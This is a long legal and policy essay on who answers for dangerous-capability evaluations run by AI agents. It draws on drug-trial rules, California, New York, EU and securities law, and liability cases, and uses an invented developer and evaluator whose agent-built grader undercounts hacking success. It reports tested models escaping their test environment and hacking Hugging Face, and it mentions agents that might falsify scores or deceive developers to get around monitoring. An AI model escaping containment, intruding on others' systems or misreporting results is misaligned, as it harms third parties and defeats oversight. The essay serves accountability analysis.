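E6(R3)'s general rules for computerised systems also apply to AI. A sponsor has to show that a system works properly before using it, with more testing where the risk is greater, and has to make sure it keeps working properly for as long as it is in use. The sponsor also keeps a list of the important systems, what each one does and who is responsible for it. An evaluator that followed these rules would retest an agent whenever its developer updated the underlying model.

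The definitions also help to settle who answers for an AI agent. A service provider is "a person or organisation", and a signature has to come from an individual. An agent is none of these, so a sponsor that gives it work has not transferred that work to anyone and remains responsible for it, as it would for work done with a spreadsheet. The result is the same in the United States, where only a contract research organisation can take over a sponsor's duties.

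In January 2025, the FDA issued draft guidance that proposed seven steps for deciding whether an AI model's output is credible enough to support a decision about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The sponsor states the question, defines what the model will do and rates the risk, which depends on how much weight the model's output carries compared with other evidence and how serious a wrong decision would be. The sponsor then plans the tests, carries them out, documents the results and decides whether the model is adequate for that use.

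In one of the FDA's examples, a drug has a life-threatening side effect, and a model predicts which participants are at low risk, who then go home after taking it instead of staying under observation. The risk rating is high because the model alone decides who goes home and a mistake could kill someone. By the same reasoning, the grading program at Tern should have had the strictest testing, because Northgate had no other evidence about the evaluated model's hacking skills and the error led to an attack on a hospital.

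The FDA's draft does not cover AI used only to save effort, such as helping to write a submission, as long as this does not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study. In a 2024 paper on AI, however, the European Medicines Agency said it expects close human supervision when AI drafts product information, because language models can produce plausible text that is wrong. The agency also makes the company applying for approval responsible for ensuring that its models and data are fit for purpose.

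In January 2026, the two agencies published ten joint principles for using AI in drug development. Their recommendations include defining each system's purpose, documenting where its data came from, and testing it together with the people who will use it. Testing people and AI together would be particularly useful for evaluator agents, because an agent's faulty code does harm only if the reviewing engineer misses the fault. But the principles are broad and nonbinding, and they do not specify how many errors a sponsor may tolerate.

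### Matching the roles

Most of the roles in a trial have a counterpart in an evaluation run by agents, though some match better than others.

| In a clinical trial | In an agent-run evaluation | Where the match is poor |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Developer | The developer also decides whether to release the product |
| Contract research organisation | Outside evaluator that builds or runs tests for the developer | No drug agency can reject all its past work |
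| Investigator | Named person who supervises one evaluation | Often nobody signs before the work starts |
| Computerised system | Evaluator agent | The agent makes choices that its users may not know about |
| Medicine under test | Tested model | The model may recognise the test, or be a copy of the evaluator agent |
| Monitor | Person outside the team who checks transcripts and code | A short schedule may leave no time for this |
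| Independent data monitoring committee | Outside experts who see results during testing | The developer decides what they see |
| Ethics committee | No close counterpart | Outsiders whom a test might harm have nobody to speak for them |
| Medicines regulator | No close counterpart | Nobody approves the model on the strength of the results |

An outside evaluator can do delegated work for a developer or review the developer's conclusions. Irregular worked much like a contract research organisation, so its clients should have supervised it. METR is closer to a data monitoring committee. It reviews a developer's conclusions, and the review would be less independent if the developer supervised it. A developer should answer for its choice of reviewer and for the information it provides, but the reviewer should answer for its own opinion.

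### Why an agent's work stays with whoever uses it

The American rule makes sense for contractors because a regulator can hold them accountable. The FDA can inspect a contractor's offices, question its staff and refuse its studies, and the contractor has money and a reputation to lose. An AI agent has no money or reputation to lose. Investigators can examine its logs, and a developer can stop using a faulty version, which is a sensible repair. But if a company could transfer a duty to an agent, nobody would answer for that duty when the agent failed.

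The ICH and European rule is therefore the better model for agents. Whoever puts an agent to work should answer for what it does, including any work it delegates to other agents. Tern would answer to Northgate for the faulty grading program, and Northgate would answer to everyone else for relying on it.

The American rule is still useful when the contractor is a company. A written list of duties would show what Tern had agreed to do, and Northgate would keep any duty not on the list. A developer could use such a list without giving up its own responsibility, which would give both companies a reason to check the grader.

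A developer should not base a release on results from an agent's harness if nobody at the company can find out whether the harness works. Some developers might object that they cannot supervise work they do not understand, especially if an agent wrote thousands of lines of code overnight. Drug companies face a version of this problem, since few executives could check a laboratory's chemistry themselves. The companies are expected to hire people who can, or to choose a simpler method.

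### No agency to reject the result

The comparison with clinical trials is weakest at enforcement. A drug company needs a regulator's approval to sell a medicine, and regulators used this power against products that GVK and Synapse had tested. An AI developer can release a model without any comparable agency accepting its capability evaluations. The developer tests its own product, judges the test and decides whether a fault is serious enough to justify a rerun. A rule that makes the developer responsible has less effect when no outsider can reject its evidence.

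A developer could partly make up for this by publishing, before the test, a list of faults that would make a result void. The list might include missing transcripts, a grader that nobody had compared with human judgements, or a crash rate above the agreed limit. The developer would also promise that, if a result was void, it would treat the model as dangerous until someone repeated the test. Outsiders would then know if it broke the promise.

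AI developers have less reason than makers of generic drugs to object that repeating a study would take too long. A new bioequivalence study could keep a medicine off the market for a year or more, whereas an evaluator can often repeat an automated test in days or weeks. Repeating a trial with human participants would take longer, and a delay of even a few weeks matters to a company with competitors.

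### Showing that a danger is absent

Carelessness also affects the results of trials and dangerous-capability evaluations differently. In a trial meant to show that a drug works better than a placebo, missing data and faulty measurements often hide the benefit, so the sponsor has a commercial reason to be careful. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, a broken harness usually produces a low score, which allows the model to be released.

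Bioequivalence studies are a closer comparison, because there too the company hopes to find nothing, in this case no important difference between two medicines. Regulators require evidence that the medicines are similar, not just a failure to find a difference. As a rule, the company must show that the whole 90 percent confidence interval for the average amount of drug reaching the blood falls between 80 and 125 percent of the amount from the original. A small or noisy study fails because its interval is too wide.

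An AI developer could accept the same burden of proof. Suppose it treats a model as dangerous if it succeeds in at least 20 percent of hacking attempts. If the model succeeds in 3 of 25 attempts, its score is 12 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 3 to 31 percent, so the developer has not shown that the model is below the threshold. With 24 successes in 200 attempts, the score is still 12 percent, but the interval is about 8 to 17 percent, so the model would pass.

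A confidence interval would not have caught Tern's error, because it measures only the effect of chance. To catch this kind of error, trial designers who want to show that two treatments are equally good sometimes add a placebo group. If the established treatment does no better than the placebo, the trial could not have detected a difference between the treatments, and a finding of "no difference" means little.

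Tern could have run the same test on an older model. The grader recognised only 12 of every 70 successful attacks, so an older model known to succeed 60 percent of the time would have scored about 10 percent. Comparing the two figures would have shown that the test was broken. The check takes a few more runs and requires no knowledge of how the agent wrote the program. It works only if people already know roughly what the older model can do, and it may miss a fault that affects only the newer one.

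### Responsible sponsors can still be biased

Critics of the drug industry object more broadly that making sponsors responsible has not made them impartial. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared studies by who had paid for them. Company-sponsored studies were 27 percent more likely to report that the product worked. They generally looked no worse on the usual measures of quality, and were better on blinding (concealing who receives which treatment).

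Some of this difference may be innocent, since companies may test only drugs that already look promising. But a sponsor can follow every rule of conduct and still choose a weak competing drug for comparison, or an outcome that favours its own product. An AI developer similarly decides which threats to test, how much effort to put into elicitation and how to word the threshold. Anthropic, for example, changed the wording of its threshold from "significantly help" to "functionally substitute". Even a thorough check of an agent's code would not reveal bias in these decisions.

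A sponsor can also choose what to publish. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (Turner et al., 2008) compared the published results of 74 trials with the FDA's own files. The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and all but one of those were published. Of the other 36, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a way that made them look positive. A doctor who read only the journals would have thought that 94 percent of the trials had succeeded, while the FDA's figure was 51 percent.

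Turner and colleagues could measure this because companies had registered their trials with the FDA and had to give it the results. Without those records, the missing trials would have been very hard to find. AI developers could similarly register their dangerous-capability evaluations by sending an outside body the plan before the first run and the results afterwards, including those of abandoned tests. The body could keep sensitive details secret and publish only how many evaluations each developer had started, finished and reported.

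## What the law requires of a developer that reports results

A developer doesn't need any American agency to accept its dangerous-capability evaluation before releasing a model, but publishing the result creates legal duties. As of December 2026, California's and the European Union's rules are in force, and New York's take effect on January 1, 2027. Six companies have also made voluntary promises to the White House, and securities law applies to any developer that sells shares to the public.

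| | Who must evaluate | Who signs or is named | Can others do the work? | If the report is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Large developers, by a method they choose and publish | The company, with any outside evaluators | Yes | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same developers | The company | Yes | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
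| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Providers of models with "systemic risk" | The company and, if it is foreign, a representative in the EU | Yes, and the Code usually requires outside evaluators too | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| White House Accord | The six signatories | Company leaders signed the Accord, but nobody has to sign a result | An outside auditor must check the controls | No legal penalty |
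| US Securities Act | Nobody | Top officers and most directors sign the share offering | Yes | Buyers of the shares can sue |

### California

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Each must explain in a published framework how it assesses models for catastrophic risk, reduces that risk and governs the process internally. The developer must review the framework every year, as the law firm ZwillGen notes.

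The law lets a developer set its own thresholds and test methods in a framework, which it must then follow or be in violation. The developer can change the framework, but it must publish any material change within 30 days and justify it. If it loosens the wording of a threshold, outsiders will at least see the new wording and the reason for it.

A large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new model. DWT's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that the summary covers the results and the involvement of any outside evaluators, and that a system card can satisfy the requirement. The developer can therefore delegate the testing, but it publishes the results as its own, and no individual has to sign them.

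SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about whether a large developer has followed its framework. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Suppose Northgate, the invented developer, had published its score of 12 percent as evidence that its model was not dangerous. Its head of safety believed the score, so the company acted in good faith. But the score was the only evidence on the question, and it came from a grading program whose grades nobody had checked against the transcripts. California's Attorney General could argue that relying on the score was unreasonable.

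Northgate might have a better defence in the definition of catastrophic risk. The definition, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must also come about in one of a few ways, and a cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. If criminals had directed the model step by step when they attacked the hospital, a false statement about the model's hacking skills might not have concerned catastrophic risk.

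The maximum penalty is $1 million, which is no more than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for any developer that meets the revenue test. Lawmakers cut it from $10 million while debating the bill, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Only the Attorney General can seek the penalty, so the hospital would need a different kind of claim.

The same amendments removed contractors from the law's whistleblower protections. A Northgate employee who assessed these risks would have some protection against retaliation for reporting a serious danger. An engineer at Tern, the outside evaluator, would have none under SB 53, although Tern's staff were best placed to know that nobody had checked the grader.

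A reader of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objected that the ban on false statements gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. The exception for reasonable statements weakens this objection, and a large developer has to publish its assessments anyway. But the law doesn't require nearly as much detail as Anthropic's August risk report gives, and a cautious lawyer might well advise a company to leave it out.

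Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state, usually within 15 days. These include harm from a catastrophic risk and a loss of control that causes death or injury, according to Mayer Brown (2025). The attacks on outside companies during the 2026 evaluations probably did not qualify, because nobody is known to have been hurt.

### New York

New York's RAISE Act originally differed more from California's SB 53, but the amended version "closely tracks" it, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. The amendments also define large developers by revenue instead of computing power, according to MoFo's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

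A developer that writes a truthful framework and report for California will have done most of what New York requires, but New York gives it 72 hours to report an incident instead of California's 15 days. That deadline could be hard to meet if the evidence is spread over millions of transcripts, as Anthropic's incomplete search in July showed. The developer would then have to report what it knew and correct the report later.

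The larger difference is that New York will have a regulator that can add to the rules. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the state's Department of Financial Services has broad power to make rules and enforce the Act. A new office within the department will administer it, and the Attorney General will also be able to enforce some of the duties, according to Davis Polk. The department could in principle require developers to record which parts of an evaluation AI agents carried out, without a new law.

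Both state laws face federal opposition. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that in December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard". An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so overriding either one would take an act of Congress or a successful challenge in court.

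### The European Union

The EU AI Act requires evaluation more directly. Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. Providers must evaluate these models with standardised, up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, and must document that testing. These duties began in August 2025, and since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines.

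A provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative there, who checks that the required documents exist and keeps copies for the authorities. The representative gives the Commission somebody to contact but does not vouch for the test results. Neither the Act nor SB 53 requires any individual to sign the results.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how a provider can comply. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show compliance another way. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined.

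In that chapter, a company commits to allocating responsibility for systemic risk at every level. It can do this by having a board committee oversee the risk and making senior executives, such as the head of research, responsible for the risks their work creates. Another executive, who does not run that work, supports and monitors them, and internal or external auditors check whether the process is sound. Under this scheme, the executive in charge of an evaluation and the manager who ran it would be responsible for an evaluator agent's faulty code, even if the company's published decision process never mentioned agents.

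The Code also says that evaluation teams should combine technical skill with knowledge of the particular risk, which they can show through a doctorate, published research or three years of relevant work. It gives 20 business days as an indication of enough time for most evaluations, while Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours. The company should also provide engineers to look for refusals and software bugs that make a model seem less capable than it is, as a bug in Tern's grader did.

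Companies usually must also bring in independent outside evaluators. They don't have to if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search early and find nobody qualified. If they find nobody qualified, they must account for the extra uncertainty when they judge the risk.

Before release, the company sends a report on the model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report includes at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's work from each relevant evaluation. Tern's grader mismarked 58 percent of attempts, so five random samples would include no mismarked attempts only about 1.3 percent of the time (0.42^5). If the grader had mismarked only 5 percent, this would happen 77 percent of the time. The office can ask for more samples, and would need to do so to find a less common fault.

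The Commission can fine a provider that breaks its duties intentionally or negligently, or that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a request for information. The maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €20 billion is €600 million. Because negligence is enough for a fine, an honest mistake is not always a defence. If Northgate had sent the Commission a score from an unchecked grader, the question would be whether a careful company would have checked the grader.

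The Commission can also test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. A developer does not need approval before releasing a model, but the Commission does not have to accept the developer's evaluation and can act before the model has harmed anyone.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, whose AI business is xAI. Trump called the Accord morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

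Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes four layers of control that the companies promised. The first is a set of controls that monitor models' capabilities and behavior, including in cybersecurity and biology, and keep models from hacking systems they should not touch. The second is an internal team that makes sure these controls work. The third is an independent outside auditor or evaluator that also assesses whether they work. The fourth is an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

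*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates that the companies agreed to on December 3. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have held a board committee meeting. No date has been set for the auditors to finish.

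It is still unclear what the auditors will do. Under the Accord, they assess whether the controls are "operating as intended". Under the December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". An auditor assessing controls might confirm that a company has a procedure for checking graders and follows it, while one monitoring model safety might check the grades. Only an auditor who checked the grades would have been sure to look at the program that produced Northgate's 12 percent.

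The dates create another problem, because the auditors are due a month before the minimum standards. Each company also writes its own standards, so an auditor could find that a company fully met a standard that was too low. A company might use the extra month to let its auditor comment on the draft. That would probably improve the standard, but the auditor would then be judging rules it had helped write.

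The Accord does not settle who may be an auditor either. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it does not specify what qualifications an auditor needs, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire a firm that had helped design its controls, or give an auditor so narrow a task that it never saw the main risk. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from stricter requirements, but the gap she describes is real. In *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), an auditor adds that rules would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones.

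In October, the government's AI task force also told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Companies that depend on the government's goodwill have reason to comply. But the Accord sets no fine for a false report, and a company could stop taking part without breaking any law that the Accord created. The signatories did accept that it might make sense to turn their promises into law later.

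### Selling shares

Securities law does not require anyone to test a model. But a company that wants to offer shares to the American public must first file a registration statement describing its business and risks, usually on Form S-1. If the statement contains an important falsehood, or leaves out a fact needed to keep it from being misleading, section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers of the shares sue without proving that anyone meant to deceive them.

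The company, its chief executive, its finance chief, its chief accountant and a majority of its directors sign the statement. All of them can be liable, along with the other directors and the banks that sell the shares. The company official who accepted the evaluation does not have to sign, so the people who answer to investors for a capability claim may know the evaluation only from a summary.

The company has almost no defence if the claim was false and important. The others can escape liability by showing that they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the claim. This due diligence defence requires the care that a prudent person would take in managing their own property. In *Escott v. BarChris* (1968), a federal court rejected it from a company's directors and bankers who had accepted the managers' answers without checking them against its records.

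A director who asked whether the hacking test was sound and accepted "yes" would be in a similar position. Asking who had written the grader, and whether anyone had compared its marks with the transcripts, would give the director a much better defence.

If an expert has prepared or certified a section, directors and other signers need only show that they had no reasonable ground to doubt it. The expert must have agreed in writing to be named, and can be liable for that section. An outside evaluator might qualify as an expert, though one that works without pay has little reason to accept the risk. An AI agent could not qualify because it has no profession and cannot consent, so a signer who relies on its report has to meet the ordinary standard of investigation.

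The wording of a disclosure can matter a great deal, as in Anthropic's amended S-1 of November 2026. Anthropic's scaling policy has a threshold for AI that greatly accelerates research, and the threshold applies whether the company has observed the acceleration or only expects it. In the filing, Anthropic disclosed that it had met this threshold based on what it expected, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

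The sentence combines a forecast with a statement about what the company has seen. American law protects many corporate forecasts from lawsuits, but not those made in a company's first public offering. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an honest opinion can mislead if the company leaves out important facts about its basis. A company that writes "we believe our model is below the threshold" implies that it has looked into the question as a reasonable investor would expect. Investors might want to know if the belief rested on a survey of 16 employees.

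Anthropic told investors what its conclusion rested on, as the Supreme Court encouraged in *Omnicare*. The second half of the sentence is easier to test. METR's estimate that AI had nearly doubled the pace of research at Anthropic doesn't make the filing false, because a speed-up can be real without meeting the threshold. But if Anthropic's own records showed it had already observed enough acceleration to meet the threshold, the sentence would be misleading, even though Anthropic admits in it that the threshold has been met. Section 11 applies to the registration statement as it reads when it takes effect, so a company can correct a draft before then.

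The sums can be far larger than the fines in California. Suppose Northgate sells 50 million shares at $40 each, and the price falls to $30 when the true hacking score comes out. The buyers could claim up to $500 million. If the defendants proved that $4 of the decline came from a general drop in the market, the maximum would fall to $300 million.

A system card is not normally part of the registration statement, so a false claim that appears only in the card would not fall under section 11. Investors could still sue under Rule 10b-5, which covers misleading statements connected with buying or selling shares, but they would have to show that the company knew the claim was false or was reckless about it. That would be hard to show if an agent made the mistake and nobody noticed, but easier if staff had warned that the grader was broken.

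### When agents did the work

None of these five sets of rules has a provision for evaluations run by AI agents. SB 53 comes closest, because it requires a developer to report when a model deceives the developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. According to Mayer Brown's summary, the developer does not have to report such deception if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit it. That exception would cover a tested model's behaviour in a deception test, but probably not an evaluator agent that secretly falsified another model's scores, because nobody had designed the work to make the agent lie. An agent that broke the grader by accident would not have deceived anyone, so this reporting requirement would not apply.

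The general duties apply to accidents. They fall on the company that publishes or files the result, whatever tools it used. A developer cannot defend against a false-statement charge by blaming the agent that got the number wrong, even if the agent ran on another company's model. If the developer has a contract that lets it recover its losses, it would still have to answer to the regulator first.

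It is harder to say what counts as reasonable care. The exception in California, the negligence test in Europe and the due diligence defence all depend on it, and regulators and courts have barely begun to apply any of them to capability evaluations. A developer could argue that it used a leading model to check the results, as its competitors do. That argument would carry some weight, but less if the developer knew that such reviewers tend to share mistakes, or if a person could have found the error in an hour.

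Suppose Northgate had run the test itself and its agent had written in its notebook, "The grader accepts only one answer format," but nobody had read the note. The company could still say that it honestly believed the score, because no person there knew of the fault. But the warning would have been in its own files, and the regulator would ask why nobody had looked. Records like this can hurt a company in court, which might tempt it to keep fewer of them. That would be a mistake for the people who sign a share offering, because they have to prove that they investigated and would have little other evidence.

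A developer can also make a false statement about how its results were checked. If it writes that "our experts reviewed every transcript" when an agent reviewed them and experts read only 50, the sentence is misleading even if the score is right. No rule in force specifically requires the developer to disclose the agent's role, but the safest course is to describe it accurately, for example by stating that an agent read 3,000 transcripts, people read 50 of them chosen at random, and they disagreed with the agent about two.

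## Who pays when an evaluation does harm or misses a danger

Fines for false reports go to governments, so anyone harmed by an evaluation usually has to sue for compensation. If a tested model breaks into a company's computers during an evaluation, the company knows what happened but still has to show that somebody is legally responsible. If an evaluation misses a dangerous capability and criminals later use the released model, the victim also has to connect the attack to a test it probably doesn't know about.

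So far, companies hacked by agents under test have paid for the cleanup themselves, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026) points out. The Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, has no plans to sue OpenAI, although he fears more attacks by agents whose creators are not accountable for them.

### Did anyone intend the break-in?

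The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorization and obtain information from it. A victim can also sue under the Act, but usually must have lost at least $5,000, which Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) lists as one of five elements of a claim. Investigating a serious intrusion can easily cost that much, so the loss is much easier to prove than intent.

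OpenAI told its models to hack inside a test, but nobody told them to attack Hugging Face. According to Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026), no court has yet decided how to judge intent when an AI system causes an intrusion. They suggest that a clause on recklessness might apply, since a company that switches off a hacking model's safeguards and leaves it a link to the outside may be ignoring a known risk. But under this clause only the damage can be reckless. The access must still be intentional, and OpenAI had built an isolated environment to prevent such access.

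The precedents that Cohen and colleagues cite have the same limitation, because both defendants had deliberately sent software to other people's machines. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a student whose self-copying program had spread through university and military computers and done more damage than he intended. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a court allowed a claim over a remote software update that had accidentally damaged a car's system.

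Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) explains that intent is easiest to prove against someone who orders an agent to break in, and hardest when the agent does something nobody could reasonably have anticipated. Between these extremes, a prosecutor might argue wilful blindness, which means deliberately avoiding confirmation of something one already suspects. Courts can treat this as knowledge. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped. This might be wilful blindness if OpenAI's staff ignored the signs, but at most carelessness if they missed them.

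British law has a similar gap. Section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access an offence only if the person intends to gain access and knows that it is unauthorised. Section 3 makes it an offence to impair a computer recklessly, but again only if the person knows that the act is unauthorised. An evaluator who leaves a connection open by mistake lacks that knowledge. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) asks whether it should also be an offence to release a dangerous system negligently or recklessly.

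Mishcon de Reya notes that after the publicity about Hugging Face, a developer will find it harder to argue that it could not have foreseen such an attack. That may matter more in a negligence case than in a criminal one, because a person can foresee a risk without intending the result.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

American courts have begun to decide who "accesses" a computer when an AI agent acts for a user. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser with an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon had told Perplexity that it did not allow this, and in March 2026 a court ordered Perplexity to stop. On August 4, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, lifted the order because Amazon was unlikely to win under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA).

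The decision depended on how the browser worked. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions, but the user's browser sends every request to Amazon. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which the judges took to mean a person. They treated the assistant as a tool and concluded that the user had accessed Amazon's computers. On September 10 the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

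The judges expressly declined to create a general rule for AI agents. They did not stop website owners from enforcing their terms of service, and they left open what happens when an agent contacts someone else's system directly.

When a tested model escapes, there is no customer to treat as the person gaining access. If the model is only a tool, the people running the test are the obvious candidates. This would help a victim identify a defendant but not prove intent, because a tool has no intentions in law and the victim couldn't attribute the model's apparent aims to the company.

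The ruling might also help a developer shift responsibility to its contractor. If the developer's servers ran the model while the contractor's machines sent the requests to the victim, the developer could argue that it had only supplied instructions, as Perplexity had, and that the contractor had gained the access. The argument is weaker here because Amazon's customers wanted the assistant to visit Amazon, whereas the contractor never wanted the model to visit the victim.

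### Negligence

A victim who sues for negligence does not have to prove intent, and the Independent Tribune describes negligence as the most likely basis for civil claims. The victim has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a loss the law recognises.

Suppose Tern, the invented evaluator, leaves a test machine connected to the internet, and the tested model deletes a small accounting firm's client records. Tern could foresee that a hacking model with an open connection might hurt a stranger, so a court would probably find that Tern owed the firm a duty of care. A quick check would have revealed the connection, so not checking was careless. The model could not have reached the firm without the connection, and the firm spent $80,000 restoring its records, so Tern would probably have to pay.

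The firm's case would be weaker if the model had only read the records. American courts often reject negligence claims for financial losses when nobody was injured and no property was damaged. In 2019, for example, California's Supreme Court rejected claims by businesses that had lost income because of a large gas leak near Los Angeles. Deleted data might count as damaged property, but a company whose only loss was the money it paid investigators might recover nothing through a negligence claim.

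OpenAI responded that California's lawsuit appeared to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). In a negligence case, an argument like this would help OpenAI only partly, because common practice is evidence of reasonable care but a whole industry can be careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few tugs carried radios then. Similarly, an evaluator that lets an agent configure a network unchecked can't defend itself solely by showing that its competitors do the same.

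### An AI agent is not an employee

If agency law applied, victims could win compensation more easily. Under it, an employer usually has to pay for harm that an employee wrongfully causes at work, even if the employer was careful. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in September over the Hugging Face attack, arguing that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

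In law, an "agent" is a person who has agreed to act for someone else. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. An AI model can't agree to a legal relationship, owe loyalty to an employer or be sued in its own right, so a court could apply agency law to it only by analogy.

Comparing the model to an employee works fairly well for deciding whether it was still doing its job. A delivery driver who speeds to finish a round is still working, but one who takes the van to the beach is not. The models that attacked Hugging Face were looking for answers to their test, so they were more like the speeding driver. The comparison helps less in deciding whether the model did anything wrong, because courts judge an employee against a reasonable person in the same job, and no such standard exists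 for a model.

This difference affects evaluator agents too. If one of Tern's engineers carelessly writes a faulty grading program, Tern is liable as the employer. If an AI agent writes the same program, a claimant may have to show that a person at Tern was careless in choosing, instructing or checking the agent. Tern could therefore reduce its liability by replacing the engineer with an agent, even though the program would be just as faulty. Courts could prevent this by treating the program as Tern's own work, whether a person or an agent wrote it.

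### California's AB 316

Since January 1, 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has barred a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in its defense that the system "autonomously caused the harm", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). If Tern's agent opened a connection to the internet, Tern could not avoid liability by arguing that the agent had acted by itself. This would be true even if another company had built the agent, because the law also covers defendants that only used the system.

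AB 316 doesn't create a new right to compensation, so the accounting firm would still have to prove negligence or another claim. Tern could argue that its conduct didn't cause the loss, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that others share the blame. The law also doesn't treat an agent's mistake as its user's carelessness, so the difference between Tern's engineer and Tern's agent largely remains.

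### The cases against OpenAI

On August 3, fifteen Republican state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records of the Hugging Face attack (Mack, *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*, 2026). A court may later penalise a company that destroys evidence after receiving such a request, even though the request is not a lawsuit. Alabama then issued a subpoena, which its attorney general announced on August 24 (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Delaware, which had approved OpenAI's restructuring a year earlier, has also served a subpoena (Baker, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

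LASST filed its suit on September 29 under California's computer crime law, which covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or causes someone or something else to access it. This wording fits a developer better than the CFAA's wording does, but LASST still has to prove knowledge. LASST cites AB 316 to prevent OpenAI from blaming its agents. It wants a court order to stop further hacking, according to Constantin's *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (2026). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". AB 316 refers to harm "to the plaintiff", and the models hacked Hugging Face, not LASST, so OpenAI will probably ask what harm LASST suffered.

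In November, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) also asks for a court order, not damages.

On November 16, California Attorney General Rob Bonta brought the most important case, accusing OpenAI of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with rights the public shares. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and chose to test them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that it had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the state.

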